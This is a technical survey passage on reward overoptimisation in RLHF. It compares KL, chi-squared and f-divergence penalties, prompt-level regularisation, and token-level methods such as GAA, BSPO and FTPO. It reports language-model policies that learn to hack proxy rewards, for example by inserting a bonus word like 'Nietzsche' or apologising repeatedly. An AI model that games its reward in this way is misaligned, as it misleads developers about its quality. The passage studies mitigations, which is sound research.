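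The formula for the optimum leads to the same conclusion. In it, $Z$ is the reference model's average value of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is infinite at every $\beta$ when the reward is heavy-tailed. The penalised objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

The theorem requires the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed under the reference model, with a finite mean. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which holds in ordinary RLHF. It doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The result therefore matters in practice only if rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

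The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with an ordinary penalty would more likely increase reward and divergence together. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts $\beta$ to hit a target divergence. They argue that once the policy reaches the allowed divergence, it can still raise the proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, and that reducing quality everywhere else can free up divergence for this.

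A companion theorem is more reassuring. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ towards zero raises the true reward without limit, so the penalty only reduces the true reward under these conditions.

Independence matters here because it is not enough for the proxy reward to be correct on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy reward is exactly right for responses more than one standard deviation from average, and has unbiased normal noise, with a standard deviation of 2, for the rest. The highest proxy scores nearly all come from mediocre responses with large positive noise, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true reward back to zero.

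Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a divergence of 13.35 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) and raised the mean reward by less than 0.03. For comparison, picking the best of 60,000 samples produces a divergence of about 10 nats.

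This makes it look unlikely that those two models allow extreme reward gains with little change from the starting point, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. If errors are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between error and true reward, as in the three-response example. Heavy tails may matter more for rewards from other sources, such as trading profits. A developer can remove heavy tails by clipping the reward, but a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

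### Penalties that charge more for rare responses

KL divergence is lenient towards rare exploits because it charges by the logarithm. Several researchers have proposed the chi-squared divergence instead, which charges by the ratio itself:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] \qquad\qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right]$$

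If a policy raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1%, the exploit contributes about 0.09 to the KL divergence and about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. Doubling the probability of a common response, from 39% to 78%, contributes 0.54 to KL and 0.78 to chi-squared. The KL penalty is therefore smaller for the exploit than for the doubling, while the chi-squared penalty is over a hundred times larger.

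A chi-squared penalty raises probabilities in proportion to reward instead of exponentially. In the three-response example, the best policy under this penalty, with a coefficient of 0.21, gives the useful answer 93% of the time and the exploit 7%, for a mean true reward of 0.86. Under the KL penalty, mean true reward never exceeded 0.48.

The improvement depends on the exploit being much rarer than the useful answer. If the rare response were excellent, with a true reward of 3, the chi-squared penalty would still limit its probability to 7%, while the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ would raise it to 54%. The case for chi-squared therefore assumes that rare, highly scored responses are more often scoring errors than good answers, which seems plausible if the reward model has seen few of them.

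*Correlated Proxies* provides a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward among the reference model's responses, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference model. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In the three-response example, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.72 because the exploit is too rare to weaken it much. At $\beta = 1.5$, the bound guarantees that the KL-penalized policy raises true reward by at least 0.08, and the actual increase is 0.10. At $\beta = 0.5$, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound does not guarantee an increase, and true reward falls. A developer could apply the bound to a real policy, but would need to estimate $\rho$ by measuring true reward on some ordinary responses.

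In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty had a small measured advantage over the KL penalty. With the best coefficient for each, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference model. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the spread between random seeds under KL, although the chi-squared results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

The paper found larger differences outside language modelling, where it also changed what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the choices two policies make in the same situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the reference policy by this measure but left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Penalising differences in the situations the policies reach worked better. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that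 writes one response to one prompt, but they may differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added the chi-squared penalty to DPO. Where DPO uses $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the implicit reward, their method, χPO, uses

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

This corresponds to penalising the sum of the two divergences. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal model under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's starting probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, these limits are about 403 and 7, ignoring constants.

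The smaller factor gives χPO a stronger guarantee than DPO. With enough comparisons, χPO comes close to the quality of any policy whose responses the preference data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might produce. Huang and colleagues show the difference with an example in which two responses, one excellent and one worthless, are so rare that the data may contain neither. If both are missing, DPO with a small $\beta$ can put most of its probability on the worthless one. A large $\beta$ avoids this but keeps the policy too close to the reference model. χPO can use a small $\beta$ and still give the unseen responses little probability. Its guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can represent the optimum and that rewards are bounded. The constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with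 the range of rewards.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. At a standard setting ($\beta = 0.05$, one pass through the data), χPO's win rate was 56.5% and DPO's was 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO's win rate fell to 48.0% and DPO's to 38.0%. With $\beta = 0.005$ and one pass, χPO still won 50.6% of comparisons, while DPO won 14.7%. DPO's win rate at that setting fell to 0.5% after four passes.

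A badly chosen setting did far less damage with χPO than with DPO, but χPO's best result was barely better than DPO's. At the same $\beta$, χPO's policy stayed much closer to the reference model, so part of the difference in damage arose because the smaller $\beta$ restrained DPO less than it restrained χPO.

KL and chi-squared belong to a larger family, the $f$-divergences, which average some convex function $f$ of the probability ratio. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analysed the whole family for training that collects new preferences as it goes. For suitable $f$, the optimum is

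$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $f(z) = z \log z$, this reduces to the exponential tilt of the KL penalty. The choice of $f$ therefore decides how steeply probability rises with reward.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for every suitable $f$, the total shortfall from the optimum over $T$ rounds of feedback grows only with $\log T$. The constant in their bound is smaller for the mixture of KL and chi-squared than for KL alone, but forward KL, which swaps the roles of the two policies, does not reduce it. The mixture also had the smaller shortfall in simulations with ten possible actions. These results are weak evidence about hacking because each shortfall is measured against the optimum of its own penalised objective, not against true reward alone, and the simulations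 involved no language model.

### How much divergence the data can support

A developer still has to decide how far to let the policy move from its starting point. The upper bound that Aouad and colleagues derived relates this choice to the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of $K$, the attainable gain in true reward scales as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$.

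The dependence on $K$ follows from the exponential tilt. Suppose the reward model is perfect and rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying this distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizing raises its mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence is then $K = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives a gain in mean reward of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

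Aouad and colleagues recommend setting $K$ near the point where the two limits meet, roughly $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. They also prove that some policy comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling if the comparisons cover every pair within a well-chosen set of responses and both $K$ and the amount of relevant data are large.

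The rule is more useful for changing a budget than for setting one. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, whatever $p$ is. But with 300,000 comparisons, the limits meet at 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and at 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is. A developer can't simply look up $p$, because it is a stylised measure of how well preferences about one prompt carry over to another.

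Aouad and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They paired the responses and used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the better one in each pair. They then trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. To test the proxies, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used each proxy to select the best of $n$. They recorded the highest average gold reward across values of $n$.

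For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for this proxy, at 95.4% against 95.1%. The square-root form fitted better for the larger proxies. The experiments therefore strongly support slow, logarithmic returns to data, but support the square root less firmly.

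Aouad and colleagues got nearly identical fits when they reweighted the sampled responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of using best-of-$n$ selection. This reweighting approximates the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, but they didn't train a policy to reach it, and they used no human labels. Their largest best-of-$n$ selection corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. Since RL uses more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, a divergence budget taken from these experiments would probably be too tight for RL.

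### Penalising changes to how the model reads the prompt

All these penalties restrict what the policy writes. In 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* introduced prompt KL regularisation, which applies to the prompt instead. A language model computes a probability distribution for the next token at every position, including within the prompt, where the next token is already fixed. The method penalises the policy for changing its predictions within the prompt from the reference model's, and does not restrict its distribution over responses.

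On three tasks of different sizes that invite hacking, standard training produced hacking rates of up to 100%. The prompt penalty kept the rates below 3% without changing the rewards or the tasks, and accuracy against the known answers was equal or better. A penalty on responses would probably lower accuracy somewhat if it reduced hacking that much.

This effect must come from the model using the same parameters to read the prompt and write the response. The derivation of the KL optimum can't explain the result because it assumes that training can set each response's probability freely, in which case a penalty on the prompt would have no effect on the response. If learning to hack involves representing the task differently, keeping the representation fixed makes the hack harder to learn.

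Two further experiments support this explanation. The first used steering, which changes a model's internal activations directly. Steering at the prompt's tokens gave better combinations of hacking rate and accuracy than steering at the response's tokens. The second swapped prompt activations between models, which could transfer hacking from one model to another or reduce it.

A policy might hack the reward without processing the prompt any differently, for instance by adding a stock phrase to every answer. The tasks also had correct answers to check against, so the results don't show whether the penalty would work as well against a reward model that overrates padding or flattery, or whether it would preserve the quality of open-ended writing.

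## Can training discourage single tokens that earn too much reward?

A KL penalty restrains every token in a response, including the many that have nothing to do with an exploit. But some exploits consist of a single word, such as "galactic", which Baldo and colleagues found in almost every story their model wrote. If training could discourage only that word, the rest of the policy could keep improving. Finding such a word is hard because the policy makes it likely, just as it does the tokens in good prose.

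### Why high probability is a poor sign of an exploit

A method that penalised every confident choice would mostly damage spelling, grammar and set phrases, because most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict. After "the United States of", for example, any competent language model is almost certain to predict "America". The method would also miss exploits in their early stages, when the policy still rarely chooses them.

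XTC ("exclude top choices") is a sampling method that drops the most probable tokens at a position to make writing less clichéd. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, point out that these aren't necessarily the tokens a model overuses. For example, a name can recur across thousands of stories without being close to certain in any one of them.

A model can also be very confident in its choice of tokens and still perform fairly well. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so a model with entropy near zero is almost sure of every choice. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares training methods for mathematical reasoning. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

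*ConfPO* (2025) uses the policy's confidence to pick the most informative tokens in each preference pair, trains only on those, and reports less overoptimisation as a result. Its explanation is that training on fewer tokens uses the KL budget more efficiently. This doesn't require identifying which tokens are exploits, which would take a further signal.

### How GAA uses the advantage

Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF (GAA), a modification of PPO, uses the advantage to detect single tokens that earn too much reward. Its premise is that good writing depends on many tokens together, so a single token that makes a response score much better more likely reflects a flaw in the reward model. Its developer also expected reward-hacking policies to lie on sharp peaks of the reward, and saw signs of this in small models.

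At each position in a response, GAA does the following:

1. It samples a token $x$ as usual, and also notes the greedy token $x^*$, the one with the highest probability. The greedy token doesn't enter the response unless it happens to be the sampled one.
2. It computes the greedy token's advantage, $A(x^*)$, by subtracting the value function's estimate for the text so far from its estimate for the text with $x^*$ added.
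3. It measures how far the greedy token's advantage exceeds that of sampled tokens, in standard deviations. Call this excess $\sigma$.
4. It updates the policy's parameters $\theta$ with two gradients, one for the sampled token and one for the greedy token.

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + a\,\nabla J_{x} + b\,\nabla J_{x^*}$$

Here $J_x$ and $J_{x^*}$ are the PPO objectives computed with the sampled and greedy advantages. If $\eta$ is the greedy token's probability, the coefficients are

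$$a = (1-\eta)(1+\sigma) + \eta(1-\sigma)^{10}$$

$$b = -(1-\eta)\,\sigma - \eta\left[1-(1-\sigma)^{10}\right]$$

GAA checks the greedy token as a substitute for the highest-valued token, which it could find only by running the value function on every token in the vocabulary at every position. This relies on the idea that training eventually makes the highest-valued token the most likely one.

With no excess, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which gives ordinary PPO. As the excess grows, $b$ becomes negative and training lowers the greedy token's probability.

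| Greedy token's probability | Excess of 0.05 | Excess of 0.2 | Excess of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $a$ = 1.00, $b$ = −0.09 | $a$ = 1.09, $b$ = −0.27 | $a$ = 1.35, $b$ = −0.55 |
| 90% | $a$ = 0.64, $b$ = −0.37 | $a$ = 0.22, $b$ = −0.82 | $a$ = 0.15, $b$ = −0.95 |

In the top row, $a$ rises above 1 to compensate for a side effect. Some parameters help to produce both the sampled token and the greedy one, and the penalty on the greedy token would otherwise cancel what they learn from the sampled token. In the bottom row, $a$ shrinks towards zero, so the policy mostly backs away from the greedy token. Where the two gradients coincide, their combined weight is

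$$a + b = 1 - 2\eta\left[1-(1-\sigma)^{10}\right]$$

For any sizeable excess, this is about $1 - 2\eta$, so learning reverses once the greedy token's probability exceeds one half.

The penalty is harsher on likely tokens because a more likely token contributes more to the average it is compared with. A greedy token with probability $\eta$ has an expected excess of only $(1-\eta)$ times the gap in value between it and the average alternative. An excess of 0.2 standard deviations therefore means that the greedy token is worth 2 standard deviations more than the average alternative if its probability is 90%, but only 0.22 more if its probability is 10%.

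GAA's developer describes $a$ as running from 0 to 2 and $b$ as never positive, which is true if $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1. But at $\sigma = 3$ and $\eta = 0.5$, $b$ would be +510, turning the penalty into a large bonus. Anyone who implements GAA has to scale or clip $\sigma$ to prevent this.

A more basic objection is that a single token can legitimately matter a great deal. In "this drug is not safe for children", the word "not" may decide whether the answer is right, and a good reward model should score it accordingly. GAA would treat it as a shortcut. The table shows that a token with 90% probability already receives a substantial penalty at an excess of 0.05 standard deviations.

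### The "Nietzsche" experiment

The developer tested GAA on GPT-2 small, training 50 policies with it and 50 with ordinary PPO. Every run used the prompt "Of the existential philosophers,". The reward came from a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. Any text containing the word "Nietzsche" received 1.0, and other texts received between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on how positive they were. A policy could therefore average more than 0.5 only by using the word.

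By the end, "Nietzsche" appeared in 85% of the outputs from ordinary PPO and 26% of those from GAA. The developer scored both groups with the same classifier, without the bonus. The difference in sentiment was −0.002 (±0.025), which is small on a scale about one point wide. GAA's policies also stayed much closer to the starting model in KL divergence, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in entropy. The developer chose the GAA-specific settings in tests with a different prompt and bonus word, so they were not tuned to this exploit.

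That is a large reduction in hacking with no measured loss of quality, but the quality measure was a sentiment classifier, which doesn't test whether text is fluent, relevant or coherent. The developer realised afterwards that a penalty for redundancy would probably have counted against ordinary PPO, but chose not to add one once the results were in.

The tie in sentiment is also less favourable to GAA than it looks. Any text containing "Nietzsche" earned 1.0 regardless of its sentiment, so improving sentiment could not raise the reward for the 85% of ordinary PPO's final outputs that contained the word. It could still raise the reward for 74% of GAA's final outputs, so GAA should have scored higher on sentiment if its policies were learning from that part of the reward. The runs may have been too short for sentiment to improve much in either group, or GAA may have slowed the learning of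 sentiment as well as the learning of the exploit.

GAA's average reward stayed below 0.5 for most of training but rose above that near the end, so the method may delay this exploit without preventing it. A developer can also delay an exploit by stopping ordinary PPO early. The experiment doesn't test whether GAA does better than this, which would require comparing it with an ordinary run stopped when "Nietzsche" had reached 26% of its outputs.

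GAA needs another forward pass for each batch and another gradient calculation. On a Tesla P100 graphics card, training took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as with ordinary PPO, and the ratio tended to be higher for longer outputs and larger batches.

The exploit also suited the method because it was a single fixed word, and GAA examines only one token per position. If two words had earned the bonus, GAA would have discouraged whichever was currently more likely, while the other could still have increased in probability. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a phrase-level exploit that nobody planted. A reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed. An apology can begin with "sorry", "I apologise", "unfortunately" or "my mistake", and GAA would have to discourage each opening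 separately.

### Can one score per response identify a token?

GAA depends on the value function's estimate of what a single token is worth, which the value function learns from scores for whole responses. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing one noisy score among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise and spread the reward model's local errors, because people judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate and don't express a preference about each token.

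Their alternative, S2T-RLHF, assigns reward to sentences before tokens. It replaces each sentence in a response with several variants, rescores the response and records how much the reward changes. It uses these changes to estimate each sentence's influence and divides the response's reward into shares that add up to the original score. A small network then splits each sentence's share among its tokens, so this step can move credit within a sentence but can't change the sentence's total. Chen and colleagues report more stable training and preference alignment competitive with other methods.

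They designed this to stabilise training, and it doesn't discourage high-reward tokens the way GAA does. The rescoring step could still help find exploits, since it directly measures how much reward a passage adds. If removing one sentence about Nietzsche halves the score of an otherwise unchanged answer, a developer has good reason to inspect that sentence. Someone would still have to judge whether the sentence deserved that reward, and rescoring many variants of every sentence would add a lot of computation.

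### Penalties on confident tokens in good responses

Token-level restraints became common in 2025 and 2026, mostly for a different purpose. Developers who train models to reason often see entropy collapse, in which the policy becomes so sure of its choices that it stops exploring. Two widely used remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, look for tokens that combine high probability with high advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the score for token $i$ as

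$$\text{cov}_i = (p_i - \bar p)\,(A_i - \bar A)$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $A_i$ is its advantage, and the bars mark averages. Other versions use the logarithm of the probability. As *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains, Clip-Cov removes a small subset of high-scoring tokens from the update by setting their gradients to zero. KL-Cov keeps them in but adds a KL penalty that holds them near the policy that generated the responses. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to just 0.02% of tokens.

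The resemblance to GAA is partly superficial. Under basic GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage, so a token scores high when the model was confident in it and the response did well. If the response did well because it contained a bonus word, commas and articles around that word that the model was equally confident in would score as high as the word itself. The product is also positive when both factors are negative, so the score can flag unlikely tokens in bad responses.

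Two later variants refine the selection of tokens, and neither restrains a token for its probability alone. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies its strongest KL penalty where the policy is already confident and the covariance is high, and no penalty where the policy is uncertain. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) smoothly reduces the weight of tokens with extreme covariance in either direction, on the grounds that a small fraction of tokens otherwise dominates the update.

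Skipping tokens can fail badly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of MATH500 problems at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that ended with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every response then failed, which left no differences in reward to learn from. Clip-Cov skipped no tokens in most updates around the collapse. At 3 billion parameters, however, it had the best average accuracy across five benchmarks.

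These results concern reasoning tasks with checkable answers and are only indirect evidence about reward hacking. *Revisiting Entropy* includes a control that GAA's experiment lacked. The control removes the same proportion of tokens as Clip-Cov but picks them at random from those with positive advantage, which separates the effect of choosing particular tokens from the effect of training on fewer of them. A similar control for GAA would apply its penalties to random tokens. If "Nietzsche" became just as rare with random penalties, the greedy advantage would not explain the word's decline under GAA.

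### Penalising tokens that the reward model has not seen

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalise tokens that would be unlikely to appear at the same point in the responses used to train the reward model. They reason that one such token makes the reward model's score for the whole response unreliable.

They checked this by sorting the responses from RLHF runs by whether they contained any unsupported tokens. They paired each response with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and had the proxy reward model and a gold model pick the better one. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on the proxy's test set. Agreement fell to 58.10% on pairs with unsupported responses, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training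 went on.

Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), changes the value function. Let $Q(s,v)$ be the total reward to expect after adding token $v$ to the text $s$, and let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data. BSPO uses

$$Q_{\text{BSPO}}(s,v) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{data}}(v \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

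where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value possible. The usual estimate for a supported token includes the tokens that may follow it, so its value also falls if the policy tends to continue with unsupported ones. Once the policy has stopped choosing unsupported tokens, the estimates for all the others are the same as in ordinary training. Dai and colleagues prove that, in theory, the policy then keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. In practice a language model gives every token some probability, so the developer has to choose a cutoff below which a token counts as unsupported.

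The extra computation is small because the reward model can estimate $\pi_{\text{data}}$ itself. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token output with a single score. Dai and colleagues kept both outputs and trained them together, which barely changed the accuracy of the scores.

The BSPO experiments used a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, which learned from 30,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. The policy started from Alpaca-7B. With all three proxies, the gold score kept rising under BSPO and finished higher than under PPO with or without a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward, or either of two methods that combined four reward models. Most of these alternatives overoptimised. BSPO's gold score also kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty were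 already getting worse.

This is better evidence than the "Nietzsche" experiment, since the exploits arose from the proxies' own errors and nobody had to know them in advance. The evidence still relies on a gold model's score to measure quality. BSPO also rules out good responses that are unlike the training data. The proxy was slightly better than chance on unsupported responses, so some of its high scores for them were deserved.

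BSPO and GAA would miss different exploits. Suppose that "Nietzsche" earned its bonus because the people who compared responses liked him. The word would then appear throughout the reward model's training data, so BSPO would not penalise it, but GAA could still detect that it earned too much. Now suppose that the policy drifts into an odd style that gains a little reward from each of a hundred tokens. No single token would earn enough for GAA to detect, but BSPO could penalise the unfamiliar ones. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't correct a reward model that learned the wrong preferences.

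*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also looks for unreliable scores, but in whole responses. It calculates the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would flip the sign of a response's advantage, and weights the response accordingly. The paper reports that this prevented hacking and raised the true reward further. The method can't locate the token responsible, but it doesn't need to because it weights whole responses.

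### Suppressing overused phrases while the model writes

Paech and colleagues avoid the reward model altogether. Their target is what they call slop, the words and phrases that language models use far more often than people do. For each pattern $p$, they compute

$$\rho(p) = \frac{\text{frequency of } p \text{ in the model's writing}}{\text{frequency of } p \text{ in human writing}}$$

They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model and compared them with human writing, using published word frequencies, stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg. In the output of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text. The word "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models they examined.

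Banning tokens that earn too much reward can also block unrelated words, because words often span several tokens. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token removes every other word that starts with it. With 8,000 banned patterns, simple token banning cut Gemma's writing score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

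The Antislop sampler waits until the whole pattern has appeared. It then returns to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0, which permits the pattern, to 1, which effectively bans it. When resampling, the method keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, so a suppressed word can still appear when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. At $s = 0.2$, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, so if the required fraction is 10%, the model writes "Tapestry". At $s = 0.4$, the sampler removed about 90% of listed patterns from ordinary writing but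 still allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

At full strength it removed every listed pattern, and the writing score rose slightly. It can also act on sentence structures, and eliminated the "not X, but Y" construction from the output of a small Qwen model. But constant backtracking reduced output per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, though Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases.

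### Training the suppression into the model

To avoid that slowdown, Paech and colleagues train the model to avoid the patterns by itself. Welleck and colleagues introduced an earlier approach, unlikelihood training, in 2020 to reduce repetition. It adds a loss of $-\log(1-p)$ for each unwanted token, where $p$ is the token's probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is $p$, so training lowers the logit most when the model is most confident in the token. The loss doesn't specify a replacement, and it raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to how likely those tokens already were.

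Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) specifies alternatives to a rejected token. Whenever the sampler backtracks, it records the text so far, the rejected token that began the pattern, and several plausible alternatives. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". FTPO trains only on that position, using a three-part loss.

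The preference loss raises each alternative above the rejected token. Write $z$ for a token's logit and $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$ for the lead of alternative $c$ over the rejected token $r$. Then

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

An alternative's weight $w_c$ drops to zero once its lead over the rejected token reaches the margin $m$. With the default margin of 2, training stops pushing up an alternative when it is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token.

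The target loss keeps the alternatives and the rejected token, together called $T$, from moving too far from their original logits:

$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(\left|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\right| - \tau,\ 0\right)^2$$

They can move by up to $\tau$ without any charge. The non-target loss applies to all the remaining tokens, $N$, and gives them no free movement:

$$L_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

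The total loss is $L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other}}$. The last two terms serve the same purpose as a KL penalty but use logits instead of probabilities. When "Elara" loses probability, other tokens must gain some, and a KL penalty would respond by adjusting tokens unrelated to the choice of name, whereas a penalty on logits leaves those tokens' logits unchanged.

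### What suppression cost in writing quality

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma with FTPO and with DPO on the same pairs, except that DPO used one alternative at a time. GPT-5 scored 1,000 stories from each model for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Claude Sonnet 4 scored much longer stories of about 30,000 tokens. Lexical diversity combines several measures of how varied the vocabulary is.

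| Gemma 3 12B | Patterns listed | Patterns suppressed | Writing score | Long-form score | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

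With the longest list, FTPO suppressed only two percentage points more than DPO, but its writing score was 13 points higher and its long-form score was almost double DPO's. The table exaggerates DPO's disadvantage, though, because all the DPO runs used $\beta = 0.1$. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising $\beta$ to 1.0 reduced DPO's quality loss to below 1%. At that setting DPO suppressed 74.7% of patterns, while FTPO suppressed 94.4%, also with a quality loss below 1%. This roughly 20-point gap is the fairest measure of FTPO's advantage because quality was about equal.

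FTPO also trades off suppression against quality, and changing its default settings shifts the balance. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the margin, suppression rose from 84.5% to 98.2%, but the writing score fell from 67.9 to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. Removing the target loss gave 94.5% suppression and a score of 39.7. A target loss eight times as strong as the default gave the best score, 69.7, but only 55.9% suppression.

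FTPO also worked on Mistral Small, suppressing 89.5% of patterns and raising the writing score by 1.7 points. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer. This suppressed just 66.4% of patterns, and the writing score fell by 1.2 points. Outside creative writing, FTPO with the 2,000-pattern list slightly lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.0% to 55.9%.

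Models, not human readers, scored the stories. Like the reward model that overrated "Okay", they scored one text at a time, so they couldn't detect repetition across texts. That may be why removing about 90% of the overused patterns barely changed Gemma's writing score. The scores are good evidence that FTPO did little damage, but they don't measure how much readers gain from the added variety.

### Overused is not the same as over-rewarded

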